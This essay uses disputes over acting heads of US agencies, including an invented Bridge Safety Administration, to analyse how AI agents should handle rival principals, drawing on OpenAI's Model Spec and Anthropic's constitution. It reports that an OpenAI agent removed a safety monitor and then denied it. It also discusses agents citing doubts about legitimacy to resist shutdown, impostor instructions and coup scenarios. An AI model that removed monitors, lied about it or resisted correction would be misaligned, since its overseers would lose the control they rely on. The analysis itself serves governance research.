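A union can help an employee whose interests differ from the agency's, and can sue when a single worker could not afford to. But winning in court may not be enough. In November 2026 a judge found that managers at the Department of Veterans Affairs had sought to "subvert" her rulings on union bargaining rights, yet declined to modify her earlier order, Government Executive reported.

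Usually only the general counsel and the Office of Legal Counsel can say within a day or two whose orders staff should follow. Critics can fairly object that these lawyers work for the president, who has a stake in the answer. The executive branch still follows the Office of Legal Counsel's 2001 opinion on first assistants, despite three defeats in appeals courts. An employee has little reason to treat such an opinion as an impartial prediction of what a court will decide.

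Employees need to know whose orders to follow before a court rules, so someone else has to decide in the meantime. If each employee decided alone, the office could go to whichever claimant was more popular with staff. A court can later reject the lawyers' answer, and an employee who followed it in good faith is unlikely to be punished.

Relying on government lawyers is defensible only when a court can still reverse the decision. If staff destroy records on the advice of the president's lawyers, a later ruling against the president will not restore the records. Staff should therefore ask to postpone irreversible work even when the Office of Legal Counsel has already backed one claimant.

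An opinion deserves more weight when it goes against the side that might have expected the lawyer's support, as McLeod's did.

### One day with two acting heads

Suppose the administrator of an invented agency, the Bridge Safety Administration, resigns. By law the deputy, Ortiz, "shall" serve in the administrator's absence. The president directs Lindqvist, a Senate-confirmed official from another department, to act instead. Ortiz and Lindqvist each email the staff as acting administrator. Lindqvist freezes new rules, and Ortiz tells everyone to continue as normal.

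Ortiz sues. The general counsel, who held the job long before the vacancy, advises in writing that staff should follow Lindqvist, though a court might disagree. The division heads accept the advice. On Tuesday, four matters need attention.

For example, a county has finished a bridge inspection and is owed $400,000 under a grant agreement that the former administrator signed. Both claimants want to pay it, so the certifying officer does not have to choose between them. She checks the documents and approves the payment under the authority she held before the vacancy.

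If Lindqvist's office told her to hold the money, she would ask the general counsel in writing whether the agency may lawfully withhold it, and would mention the Impoundment Control Act. She could also write to the Comptroller General, but an answer would probably take weeks, and GAO might decline because of Ortiz's lawsuit.

Ortiz wants to publish a new rule on bridge inspections by Friday, but Lindqvist has forbidden it under a freeze. The rule team stops work because the general counsel has advised staff to follow Lindqvist and a pause is easy to reverse. The team saves the draft and the public comments so it can restart quickly.

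Publishing the rule would be riskier, because it may be void if the law lets only the administrator issue it and Ortiz turns out not to hold that office. If Congress has set a deadline for the rule, the team should tell the general counsel now, since an order to miss it might require staff to break the law.

Lindqvist tells the personnel office to fire a branch chief that day for forwarding Ortiz's emails. A court or the Merit Systems Protection Board could reinstate the branch chief, but that might take years. The personnel officer should therefore treat the dismissal as irreversible in practice and ask the general counsel who has the power to order it.

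Civil service law normally requires an agency to give a protected employee 30 days' written notice before removal. An order to dismiss the branch chief without notice would therefore probably require the personnel officer to break a statute, and an employee may refuse such an order. The administration might argue that the president's constitutional powers override the notice requirement, so the officer should get the general counsel's written answer before refusing. If Lindqvist agrees to lawful notice instead, the branch chief stays in the job for at least another month.

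A reporter asks for every email that either claimant has sent to staff. Ortiz, one of the claimants, wants to release them, and Lindqvist, the other, wants to wait until the lawsuit ends. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency normally has 20 working days to respond, whoever is in charge, so the records officer immediately preserves and collects both claimants' emails.

Releasing the emails can't be undone, but nobody has to release them on Tuesday. The records officer can first ask the general counsel whether any of them are exempt from disclosure. If either claimant asks the officer to delete emails, the officer should refuse, because federal law prohibits the unauthorised destruction of government records.

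On Thursday a judge orders Lindqvist to stop acting as administrator. The general counsel confirms that the order is in force and covers the whole agency, and staff start following Ortiz that afternoon. The rule team resumes work on its draft, having lost three days. Ortiz can withdraw any notice to the branch chief, and nobody has to undo the grant payment or the records search. An appeals court could still suspend the order the following week, so the rule team has good reason to ask Ortiz for a few more days before publishing.

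## Conflicting instructions to AI models: published rules and test results

The people who instruct an AI system can disagree, as the two acting directors of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in 2017. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system is meant to follow, and most commercial systems have several. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI limits what the model may do, the bank tells it how to deal with customers, and a customer may well ask for a discount that the bank has told it not to offer.

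An order of authority ranks the principals so that when their instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one's prevails. Much of the current practice goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to put the system's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in material the model retrieves. AI companies now publish documents describing how their models should behave, and OpenAI's is particularly detailed about ranking.

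### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and its order of authority the "chain of command". It last revised both on 29 October 2026. Under the new version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is therefore probably still a good guide to how the ranking works, though some details may have changed. It has these levels:

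| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | Root |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model, plus some OpenAI defaults | Root and system; developers can also change the defaults |
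| User | The people using the product, plus some OpenAI defaults | Every level above; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Every level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Web pages, tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | The model should ignore instructions here unless a principal has given them authority |

The model is supposed to collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. It should follow the rest. The bank's ban on discounts would override the customer's request, whatever the customer's reasons, unless the ban broke one of OpenAI's own rules.

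OpenAI has explained why it wants models to follow a ranking of instructions even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal "autonomously". If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for all their users. This reasoning resembles Max Weber's account of obedience to an office.

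In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI wants the model to go beyond literal obedience and work out what people are trying to achieve, while treating their instructions as ordinarily the clearest evidence of it, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, the model may warn that the user could regret it. But Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and the same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. In a federal agency, the nearest equivalent is an employee who puts an objection in writing and then does the work.

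### When two people have the same rank

Under the 2025 rule, if two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the model should follow the later one. If it cannot tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should assume that the earlier context still matters.

Following the later instruction is sensible when one person changes their mind. A user who asks for a summary in French and then in English presumably wants English. The rule works badly when two people claim the same position, because the order in which they write doesn't show which of them is entitled to give instructions.

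The rule that later instructions replace earlier ones would work badly in a dispute like the one at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where Leandra English and Mick Mulvaney took turns emailing staff, twice each, over two days. If both had been users in one conversation with an AI system, and each message had contradicted the one before, a model that applied the rule literally would have changed sides three times. Mulvaney's instruction to ignore English would not have helped him, because her next message would have replaced it.

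A developer could prevent this by telling the model in advance whose messages to follow. Developers' instructions take priority over users', so a message from English could not override that one. In roughly the same way, the president's choice under the Vacancies Act prevails over the first assistant, no matter who emailed the staff last.

OpenAI took a different approach to conflicts between its own root rules, where the model "should default to inaction". That rule doesn't cover conflicts between people, and applying it to rival claimants would not guarantee neutrality, because one of them may want nothing to happen. For example, an employee at the bureau who did nothing was complying with Mulvaney's freeze.

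### How the model learns who is giving the order

The Model Spec ranks roles such as "developer" and "user", and the software around the model decides who fills them by labelling each message. The 2025 text specifies that these labels are "always set externally by the application". A bureau employee who received two emails signed "Acting Director" could compare them and ask a lawyer which signature was valid. If a model receives two messages labelled "user", the labels in effect give both senders the same authority.

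Labels make some impostors easy to deal with. An instruction on a web page to send the model's files to a stranger has no authority, however official it sounds. The same goes for a letter of appointment that someone pastes into a conversation as quoted text. The model can read the letter as information, but orders in it do not count unless someone with authority has decided that they should.

A message's label doesn't prove who wrote it. Someone who takes over a developer's account can send messages with a developer's authority. OpenAI also lets developers include "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. In applications that other companies build, the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is a user separate from the developer.

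If two executives each claimed to run the bank in the earlier example, the assistant would therefore follow whichever one controlled the application. Similarly, Pete Marocco could cancel two foundations' grants in 2025 once he controlled their offices.

Principals may also not know that someone has overruled them. Users typically see only their own messages, the model's replies and sometimes its exchanges with tools, so they may be unaware of the developer's instructions. Developers may be unaware of OpenAI's. By contrast, English and Mulvaney each knew that the other was writing to staff. In a long dispute, earlier instructions may also be lost. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, prioritizing keeping the newest and most relevant material. This could remove an early message that established who was in charge.

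### Changes in 2026 that bear on illegitimate orders

In the October 2026 version, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of the main sources of risk, separately from harmful requests by users and developers. It also now tells the model not to get around a prohibition by acting indirectly or delegating the task, including to another AI agent.

A new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. The model should report any sign that this oversight has been compromised, and may voice disagreement with decisions. This comes closest to the situation of an employee who suspects that the person giving orders has no right to. But the model must be able to recognise a usurper before it can report one. That may be easy when a stranger has stolen a password, but when two people each have documents and lawyers, as at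 the Library of Congress, it is much less clear whose control compromises oversight.

OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects, meaning the unintended consequences of a task, from the root level to the user level. Nobody could override the rule before, but now whoever occupies the user's role can do so explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. If that is right, someone who wrongly occupies the user's role gains little from it.

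OpenAI kept a related rule at the root level. The model should treat its side effects as real even when someone describes the task as a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This guards against the common excuse that a task isn't real, but the model still needs to know who may give such instructions.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. This is a weakness for disputed authority, because knowing to ignore a hacker doesn't help a model much when a deputy and a presidential appointee both have a plausible claim to be in charge.

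### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, describes it as the "final authority" on its vision for the model, and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Giving one document priority over others is a different matter from choosing which of two people to obey.

The constitution also differs from the Model Spec in method. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and thinks that explaining its intentions and reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have increased the difference.

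Each method has a drawback when authority is in doubt. A rule such as "the later message wins" is predictable, but it can give an absurd answer in a case its writers did not foresee. A model that relies on judgement might detect that two people are competing for one post, but it could also follow whichever of them is more persuasive.

An earlier commentary, Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, lists claims of authority among the unresolved questions, grouped with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its limits) and prompt injections (commands hidden in material the model reads). The grouping makes sense for security, because falsely claiming to be someone important is an easy way to attack a model. Rival claimants are a harder problem because neither is necessarily lying; English and Mulvaney, for example, could each cite a statute.

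Mowshowitz's first question about the constitution was how and when Anthropic would amend it. Whoever can change such rules can change whose instructions take priority, so a dispute over who runs an AI company could affect its models through their training as well as through the messages they receive.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its in-house models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Its stated aim is for people to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (Revell, 2026). Microsoft is still asking for feedback on the draft.

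The ban on resisting shutdown settles what a model should do when a person wants it to stop before the task is finished, but not whose instructions it should follow when two people want the task done differently. The ban on hiding reasoning could still help in that case, because the people in charge could see which claimant the model had followed and why.

### What the test scores measure

Companies do not claim that their models always follow these documents. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and its constitution. A week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

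OpenAI has measured how well its models comply, with a set of tests that covers the whole Model Spec. The overall compliance rates were:

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, generally did better than the quicker "Instant" models released around the same time. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking, so compliance has not risen steadily. OpenAI also reported that its models had improved at respecting the chain of command.

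The overall rates are a weak guide to how models handle conflicts of authority, because they combine results on the chain of command with results on matters such as personality and tone. A model could gain several points by improving its tone without getting better at deciding whom to obey, and a rate of 87 percent does not mean that it obeys the right party 87 times in 100. The results are also not independent, since OpenAI wrote the rules, built the test and trained the models.

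These rates also don't measure what a model does when two people claim the same role. A test of that would need two senders with the same label, each claiming a right to it, some evidence about which one was entitled to it, and a correct answer that did not depend on who wrote last. If graders applied the 2025 rule on later messages literally, a model could earn full marks by obeying English and then switching to Mulvaney when he sent a later message.

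## What the agency disputes suggest for AI systems with rival principals

Suppose the Bridge Safety Administration, the invented agency with two acting heads, has put an AI agent in charge of its correspondence and payments, and the agent can send emails and move money without a person approving each step. On Monday morning Ortiz, the deputy, orders the agent to pay 300 grants due that week. Lindqvist, the president's choice, orders it to hold every payment and tell sixty counties by email that their grants are over. Both write from accounts that the agent accepts as the administrator's.

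The rankings that AI companies publish do not settle this, because they sort instructions by role. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for example, puts the company's instructions first, then those of operators, who deploy the model, then those of users. Ortiz and Lindqvist both claim to speak for the agency, which would be the operator.

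The agent's designers could give it one of four rules:

- Obey whoever the last undisputed record lists as head.
- Obey whoever a referee picks, if the agency chose the referee before the dispute.
- Do only what both claimants accept, and hold anything that nobody could undo.
- Work out for itself who lawfully holds the office.

The agency disputes suggest how each rule could go wrong. They involved people, not AI agents, so applying the rules to them is a thought experiment and the results are inferences.

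### Obeying the last undisputed record

Software can already keep the kind of record this rule needs. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research, describes permission records that link a person's identity to the orders they may give and the resources those orders cover. The system can then log each action under the name of whoever authorised it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) sets out a notation for listing which operations each person or agent may perform, on what, and with whose approval.

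At the Bridge Safety Administration, the agent would look up the administrator and find that the administrator has resigned. If the record also contains a line of succession, the agent would follow it to Ortiz, whose place as deputy nobody disputes. The answer would not change with each new email, as it would if later instructions replaced earlier ones.

However, the rule favors whoever made the last entry in the record. Richard Cordray made Leandra English deputy director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at noon on his final day. An AI agent that relied on the record would have followed her on Monday, although the president had named Mick Mulvaney acting director and a judge refused to remove him the next day.

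The rule also lets an official who has lost the job keep control by objecting. Edwin Stanton was the undisputed secretary of war until President Johnson moved against him. While Stanton contested his dismissal in 1868, an agent following the last undisputed record would have kept obeying him. An expiry date on each entry would help, much as the 210-day limit does for acting officers, but the agent would then need another way to decide whom to follow once the entry expired.

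A claimant may also seize the record. Pete Marocco apparently gained control of two foundations' systems along with their offices in 2025, and someone in that position could enter his own name. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a country, suggests a defence against a related problem. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of an AI model right after training, save it in several safe places and regularly check that the model still matches.

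An agency could do the same with its authority record and leave copies of the fingerprint with Congress's auditors and a court, so outsiders would notice if anyone changed an entry. The fingerprint would not expose an impostor who had the real administrator's password, because the record would be unchanged and the orders would appear to come from the right person.

### Obeying a referee chosen in advance

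*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that work for different people, explains why those people have to choose an arbiter early. A person who is in charge of two agents can settle any conflict between them. When the agents answer to independent people, nobody has that authority, so the people must reach agreement, apply an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand or go to an arbiter they both recognise.

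Rival heads of an agency are a harder case than the one *MPAC* addresses. In its example, Alice and Bob each have real authority over their own agent. Ortiz and Lindqvist claim the same authority over the same agent, and each denies that the other has any. They are unlikely to agree on an arbiter on Monday morning, so the agency should choose one before anyone knows which side the choice will help. Forethought similarly argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards against coups if they do not know who will be in a position to seize power.

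If the Bridge Safety Administration's referee is its general counsel, the agent could have an answer within hours. The general counsel advises following Lindqvist, so the agent holds the payments. The staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reached their decision in roughly this way in 2017.

At the Library of Congress, the choice of who settled the dispute would have decided the outcome, because the Library's general counsel and the Justice Department were on opposite sides.

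Anyone inside the executive branch who settles these disputes works under the president, who is an interested party. According to *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on executive power, the president has the final say on legal interpretation within the branch and can organise the advice he receives "basically however he likes". Nearly every administration since Ford's has accepted that the president's lawyers should not simply approve whatever he wants. An AI agent programmed to obey those lawyers would depend on each new president accepting this too.

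Courts are more independent, but giving them direct control of AI agents is also risky. O'Keefe et al. (2025), who propose designing AI agents to follow the law, consider what would happen if one trial judge could change how every such agent interprets it. Even an honest judge's mistake or unusual legal philosophy would then spread much further than it does now. They suggest sending these disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country, and note that Congress already has three-judge panels hear certain election cases first.

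O'Keefe et al. leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch's agents to refuse to follow a legal interpretation the president has issued. If Congress could not, a rule that ranked the courts' interpretations above those of the president's lawyers might itself be unconstitutional.

Forethought worries that a committee with the power to interpret an AI system's rules could use it to stage a coup. Courts cannot do this today because people would stop following them if their rulings became unreasonable enough. For example, the military would probably not support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the other two branches. AI agents that deferred completely to the court would remove that check. Forethought thinks it is more promising for agents to predict what the committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well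 defined.

In a dispute over one agency, a referee is more likely to be slow or biased than to seize control of the country. The general counsel could therefore give a quick provisional answer that a court can override, and the agent could rely on it only for reversible work.

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, asks whether government AI agents could comply with court orders automatically. The agency disputes show that such an agent would have to identify what each order covers and whether it is still in force. The order against John Sarcone was narrow and the one for the Institute of Peace was short-lived, so an agent that treated either as settling who ran the institution would soon have been wrong.

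### Doing what both sides accept and holding the rest

Of the four rules, this one is closest to what staff can sensibly do while they wait for a court. Researchers have tested parts of it in software. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* lists safeguards such as giving an agent the least access it needs, requiring extra approval for consequential operations and recording where each instruction came from.

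At the Bridge Safety Administration, the agent would keep answering routine letters. It would not send the sixty termination emails, because Ortiz objects, or make the payments, because Lindqvist objects. Withholding the payments would give Lindqvist what he ordered, just as any staff who paused their work in 2017 gave Mulvaney what he ordered.

A claimant could paralyse the agency by objecting to everything, and so could a stranger unless the designers specify who counts as a claimant. They might require a document signed by the president, or a statute that gives the job to the holder of a particular post. In most of the recent disputes, each side could have produced one or the other, while someone with a stolen password probably could not.

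The designers could instead tell the agent to continue whatever the last undisputed head approved. That would favour the side that wants continuity, which was English's side at the bureau. Since no default is neutral, it makes more sense to compare the harm each possible mistake would do.

An AI agent can decide whether to carry out a disputed order or wait by roughly comparing the expected harm of each. Let *p* be the probability that the person giving the order lawfully holds the office, *W* the harm of carrying out the order if that person does not, and *D* the harm of waiting if that person does. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* for carrying out the order and *p* × *D* for waiting, so the agent should carry it out only if *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

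Suppose, using invented figures, that sending a termination email by mistake does 95 units of harm, because the county lays off its bridge inspectors, and needlessly delaying it for a week does 5. The agent should then send the emails only if it is more than 95 percent sure that Lindqvist holds the office. A mistaken grant payment might do only 20 units of harm, because the agency can usually recover the money, while a needless delay does 80, because counties cannot pay their contractors. The agent should pay if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that Ortiz is the lawful head.

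The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff owe obedience to the office, because the agent might obey Ortiz on payments while believing that Lindqvist is probably in charge. The designers could count disobeying the lawful head as a harm in itself, which would raise the threshold. The agent or its referee would still have to form a view of the law to estimate the probability that Lindqvist is in charge.

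A time limit on each hold would reduce some of these problems, because an open-ended hold gives the claimant who prefers inaction a reason to prolong the dispute. The agent could tell both claimants and the referee what it is holding and when the hold ends, and then follow the referee's answer.

### Judging the law for itself

O'Keefe et al. propose that AI agents refuse illegal orders and not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their principal into trouble. They think henchmen would be most dangerous in government, because the threat of prosecution or lawsuits can deter human officials from abusing their power but would not deter a henchman.

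O'Keefe et al. draw on the law that governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Such a person need not follow instructions that "exceed the legal limits on the principal's right to direct action". An order from someone who does not lawfully hold the office seems to fit that description. But their main example is a prison warden who deliberately has a prisoner's medicine withheld. That order is illegal whoever the warden is, so the example does not show how an agent should judge a disputed claim to office.

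O'Keefe et al. consider two ways for an agent to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but it might then reach very unusual conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to a human authority. Prediction works poorly for questions that never reach a court, including many about laws that bind only the executive branch.

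An agent predicting a court's ruling also could not factor in its own ability to influence the result, for instance by hiding evidence or persuading the president to pardon it. Federal judges make a similar prediction when they have to guess how a state's highest court would rule, and they may not base that guess on one of the court's judges taking bribes.

By July 2025, the executive branch's lawyers had maintained for more than twenty years that a first assistant named after a vacancy began could become acting head. An AI agent that correctly predicted the appeals courts' rulings would have rejected Alina Habba's claim to lead the US attorney's office in New Jersey months before the courts did. But the decision on the New York office drew a dissent, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the one on the Nevada office. An honest agent would therefore have given a probability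 that Habba's claim was valid instead of just naming the lawful leader.

Missing facts are probably now a bigger obstacle than weak legal reasoning for an AI agent deciding whose orders to follow. The agent may be unable to check a claimant's pay grade or whether the president signed anything. Legal reasoning has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that a 2022 OpenAI model earned no better than a B on law school exams, while a 2025 one earned several A+ grades. Models have improved a good deal since then.

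The more serious objection concerns control of the agent itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of how autonomous systems fail, defines corrigibility as an agent's willingness to let authorised people correct, modify or shut it down. In its terms, a corrigible agent defers to legitimate principals, while a submissive one follows anyone, including people with malicious aims. According to the paper, how to design an agent that defers to legitimate authority and still resists misuse is an unsolved problem.

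An agent that checks whether its overseer is legitimate could use doubts about legitimacy as an excuse to refuse shutdown. Under the Vacancies Act it would have plenty to dispute, such as whether a firing creates a vacancy or whether a withdrawn nominee may serve again. If training has left the agent with goals of its own, it would have a motive to find the arguments against its overseer convincing. But an agent that never checks will work for anyone who gets hold of the right account.

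Forethought describes one scenario in which the second fault could matter on a larger scale. An army deploys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup. Forethought also asks what AI systems should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal, but does not propose an answer.

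Giving the agent more legal judgement would not fully solve this, because military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade it to support them. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) says that how concentrated power becomes will depend partly on whether AI systems refuse to help with coups, but it takes no position on whether an AI system should generally do what is ethical or what it is told.

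One way to limit both dangers is to restrict how the agent may act on its own view of who is in charge. Doubt about a claimant's authority could justify a brief pause and a report, but not following the rival's orders or resisting shutdown. Either claimant could stop the agent, so a usurper could switch it off, but people would then have to take over its work, and some of them might refuse.

Federal law similarly protects employees who refuse illegal orders but not, as far as is known, those who merely doubt that their boss holds office legally. An AI agent could likewise refuse to destroy records no matter who asked, and leave the question of Lindqvist's appointment to the referee. This would not protect the agency from a usurper who gives only lawful orders, such as a temporary freeze on new rules. Where courts still work, they can reverse most of what such a person does.

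An AI agent's reports would be useful even if it took no view on who was right. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, and Lawfare asks whether government AI could report automatically to Congress. In an agency dispute, the agent could report that two people claim the office and list what each has ordered.

### The four rules in three real disputes

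| Dispute | Last undisputed record | Referee | Only what both sides accept | The agent's own legal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, November 2017 | English, as the new deputy | Mulvaney, if the general counsel decides | Routine work goes on; new rules wait, as Mulvaney wanted | Probably Mulvaney, though the word "shall" in the bureau's statute helps English |
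| Library of Congress, May 2025 | Robert Newlen | Newlen, if the Library's general counsel decides; probably Todd Blanche, if the Justice Department does | Copyright registration goes on; Shira Perlmutter stays in her job, as she wanted | Probably Newlen, though judges have differed |
| US attorney for northern New York, after the firing of Donald Kinsella in February 2026 | Nobody, since earlier terms had run out | Probably Sarcone, if the Justice Department decides | Ordinary prosecutions go on | Neither claimant |

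In the New York dispute, if the agent had relied on the Justice Department, it would probably have obeyed someone who did not lawfully hold the office. If it had judged the law for itself, it would have had no one local to obey, so it would have needed an instruction to go to the next undisputed superior, in this case the Attorney General.

The rules work better together than alone. The agent can follow the record in ordinary business and let the referee decide disputes over reversible work. It can delay irreversible steps until a fixed date, and use its own legal judgement only to refuse acts that would be illegal whoever ordered them.

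At the Bridge Safety Administration, the agent would report both sets of orders to the general counsel on Monday. Once the general counsel had advised following Lindqvist, the agent would hold the payments and warn that holding money Congress has provided may be illegal. It would delay the termination emails for a week. When the judge rules for Ortiz on Thursday, the agent would make the payments and cancel the emails, so no county would have lost its grant by mistake.

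Such a combination would need testing before anyone relied on it. Forethought rejects simple answers to ambiguous cases and recommends a very large effort to find unusual cases and check how both the rules and the models handle them. The agency disputes could supply some of these cases, since their documents are public and courts have ruled on several. Testers would have to leave out questions that judges have not settled, or grade the agent on how it handled its uncertainty about them.

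### Where the comparison breaks down

An agency has many employees, who can disagree with one another, resign or sue, as some did in 2025. O'Keefe et al. count this "diverse and imperfectly loyal" workforce among the main protections against tyranny and argue that replacing it with obedient AI would weaken those protections.

The difference between a staff of many people and a single AI agent is real but easy to exaggerate. In 2017, hundreds of employees at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in effect followed one lawyer's advice, and a single agent relying on the same lawyer would probably have made the same choice. But with a single agent, there would have been no minority who objected and no possibility that more people would join them.

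Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, offices in every branch of government use the same few leading models, so even a small bias introduced by their makers would spread widely. If one copy accepted a doubtful letter of appointment, others would probably accept similar letters at other agencies. Using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military AI, would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the suppliers may train their models on similar material.

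Lawfare warns that AI could let the government act faster than judges can stop it, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards. When a judge first ruled on the bureau in 2017, someone could still have lifted Mulvaney's freeze, whereas an AI agent could cancel every grant in an agency within minutes. But software also makes delay easier to enforce, because designers can build in a waiting period that an impatient boss cannot talk the agent into skipping.

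An agent may also have no way to check a message. When strangers brought unconfirmed papers to the Copyright Office, staff could keep the doors shut and call a lawyer, but an agent would receive only text and an account name. Digital signatures would help it detect a forgery, but a genuine signature proves little if the claimant has taken over the office that issues signatures.

Whoever controls an AI system can change its rule for deciding whose orders to follow. A claimant who controls an agency's AI could have it adjusted to recognise only him, whereas nobody could retrain Leandra English to recognise Mulvaney. Forethought notes that technical staff often make such adjustments in ordinary research, and that any of them could produce a model that ignores its original rules. It recommends requiring several people's permission to access unrestricted models and writing limits into contracts,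 which the government cannot alter alone.

Contracts protect an AI agent's rules only while the government keeps the supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of citizens. The defence secretary threatened to end a $200 million contract, and the company lost it, according to Deseret News (2026). A claimant who dislikes an agent's refusals could replace the agent, although that takes longer than sending an email and is harder to hide.

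English could sue, and a payment officer can write to the Comptroller General, but an AI agent cannot take a question to court itself and has to persuade a person to ask on its behalf. O'Keefe et al. propose treating AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties but not rights. At a 2025 workshop on the proposal, some participants objected that nobody could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law unless it had some rights in the process, such as the right to a lawyer or an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed in their report on the workshop.

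People harmed by an AI agent's mistake may also have less legal recourse. O'Keefe et al. imagine an AI prison warden that deceives medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner could have sued a human warden under federal civil rights law, but that law allows suits only against a "person". If the state has strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

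An AI agent also has no money to lose, so an agency that wants someone to remain personally liable for illegal payments, as certifying officers are now, would need to keep a person in that job.
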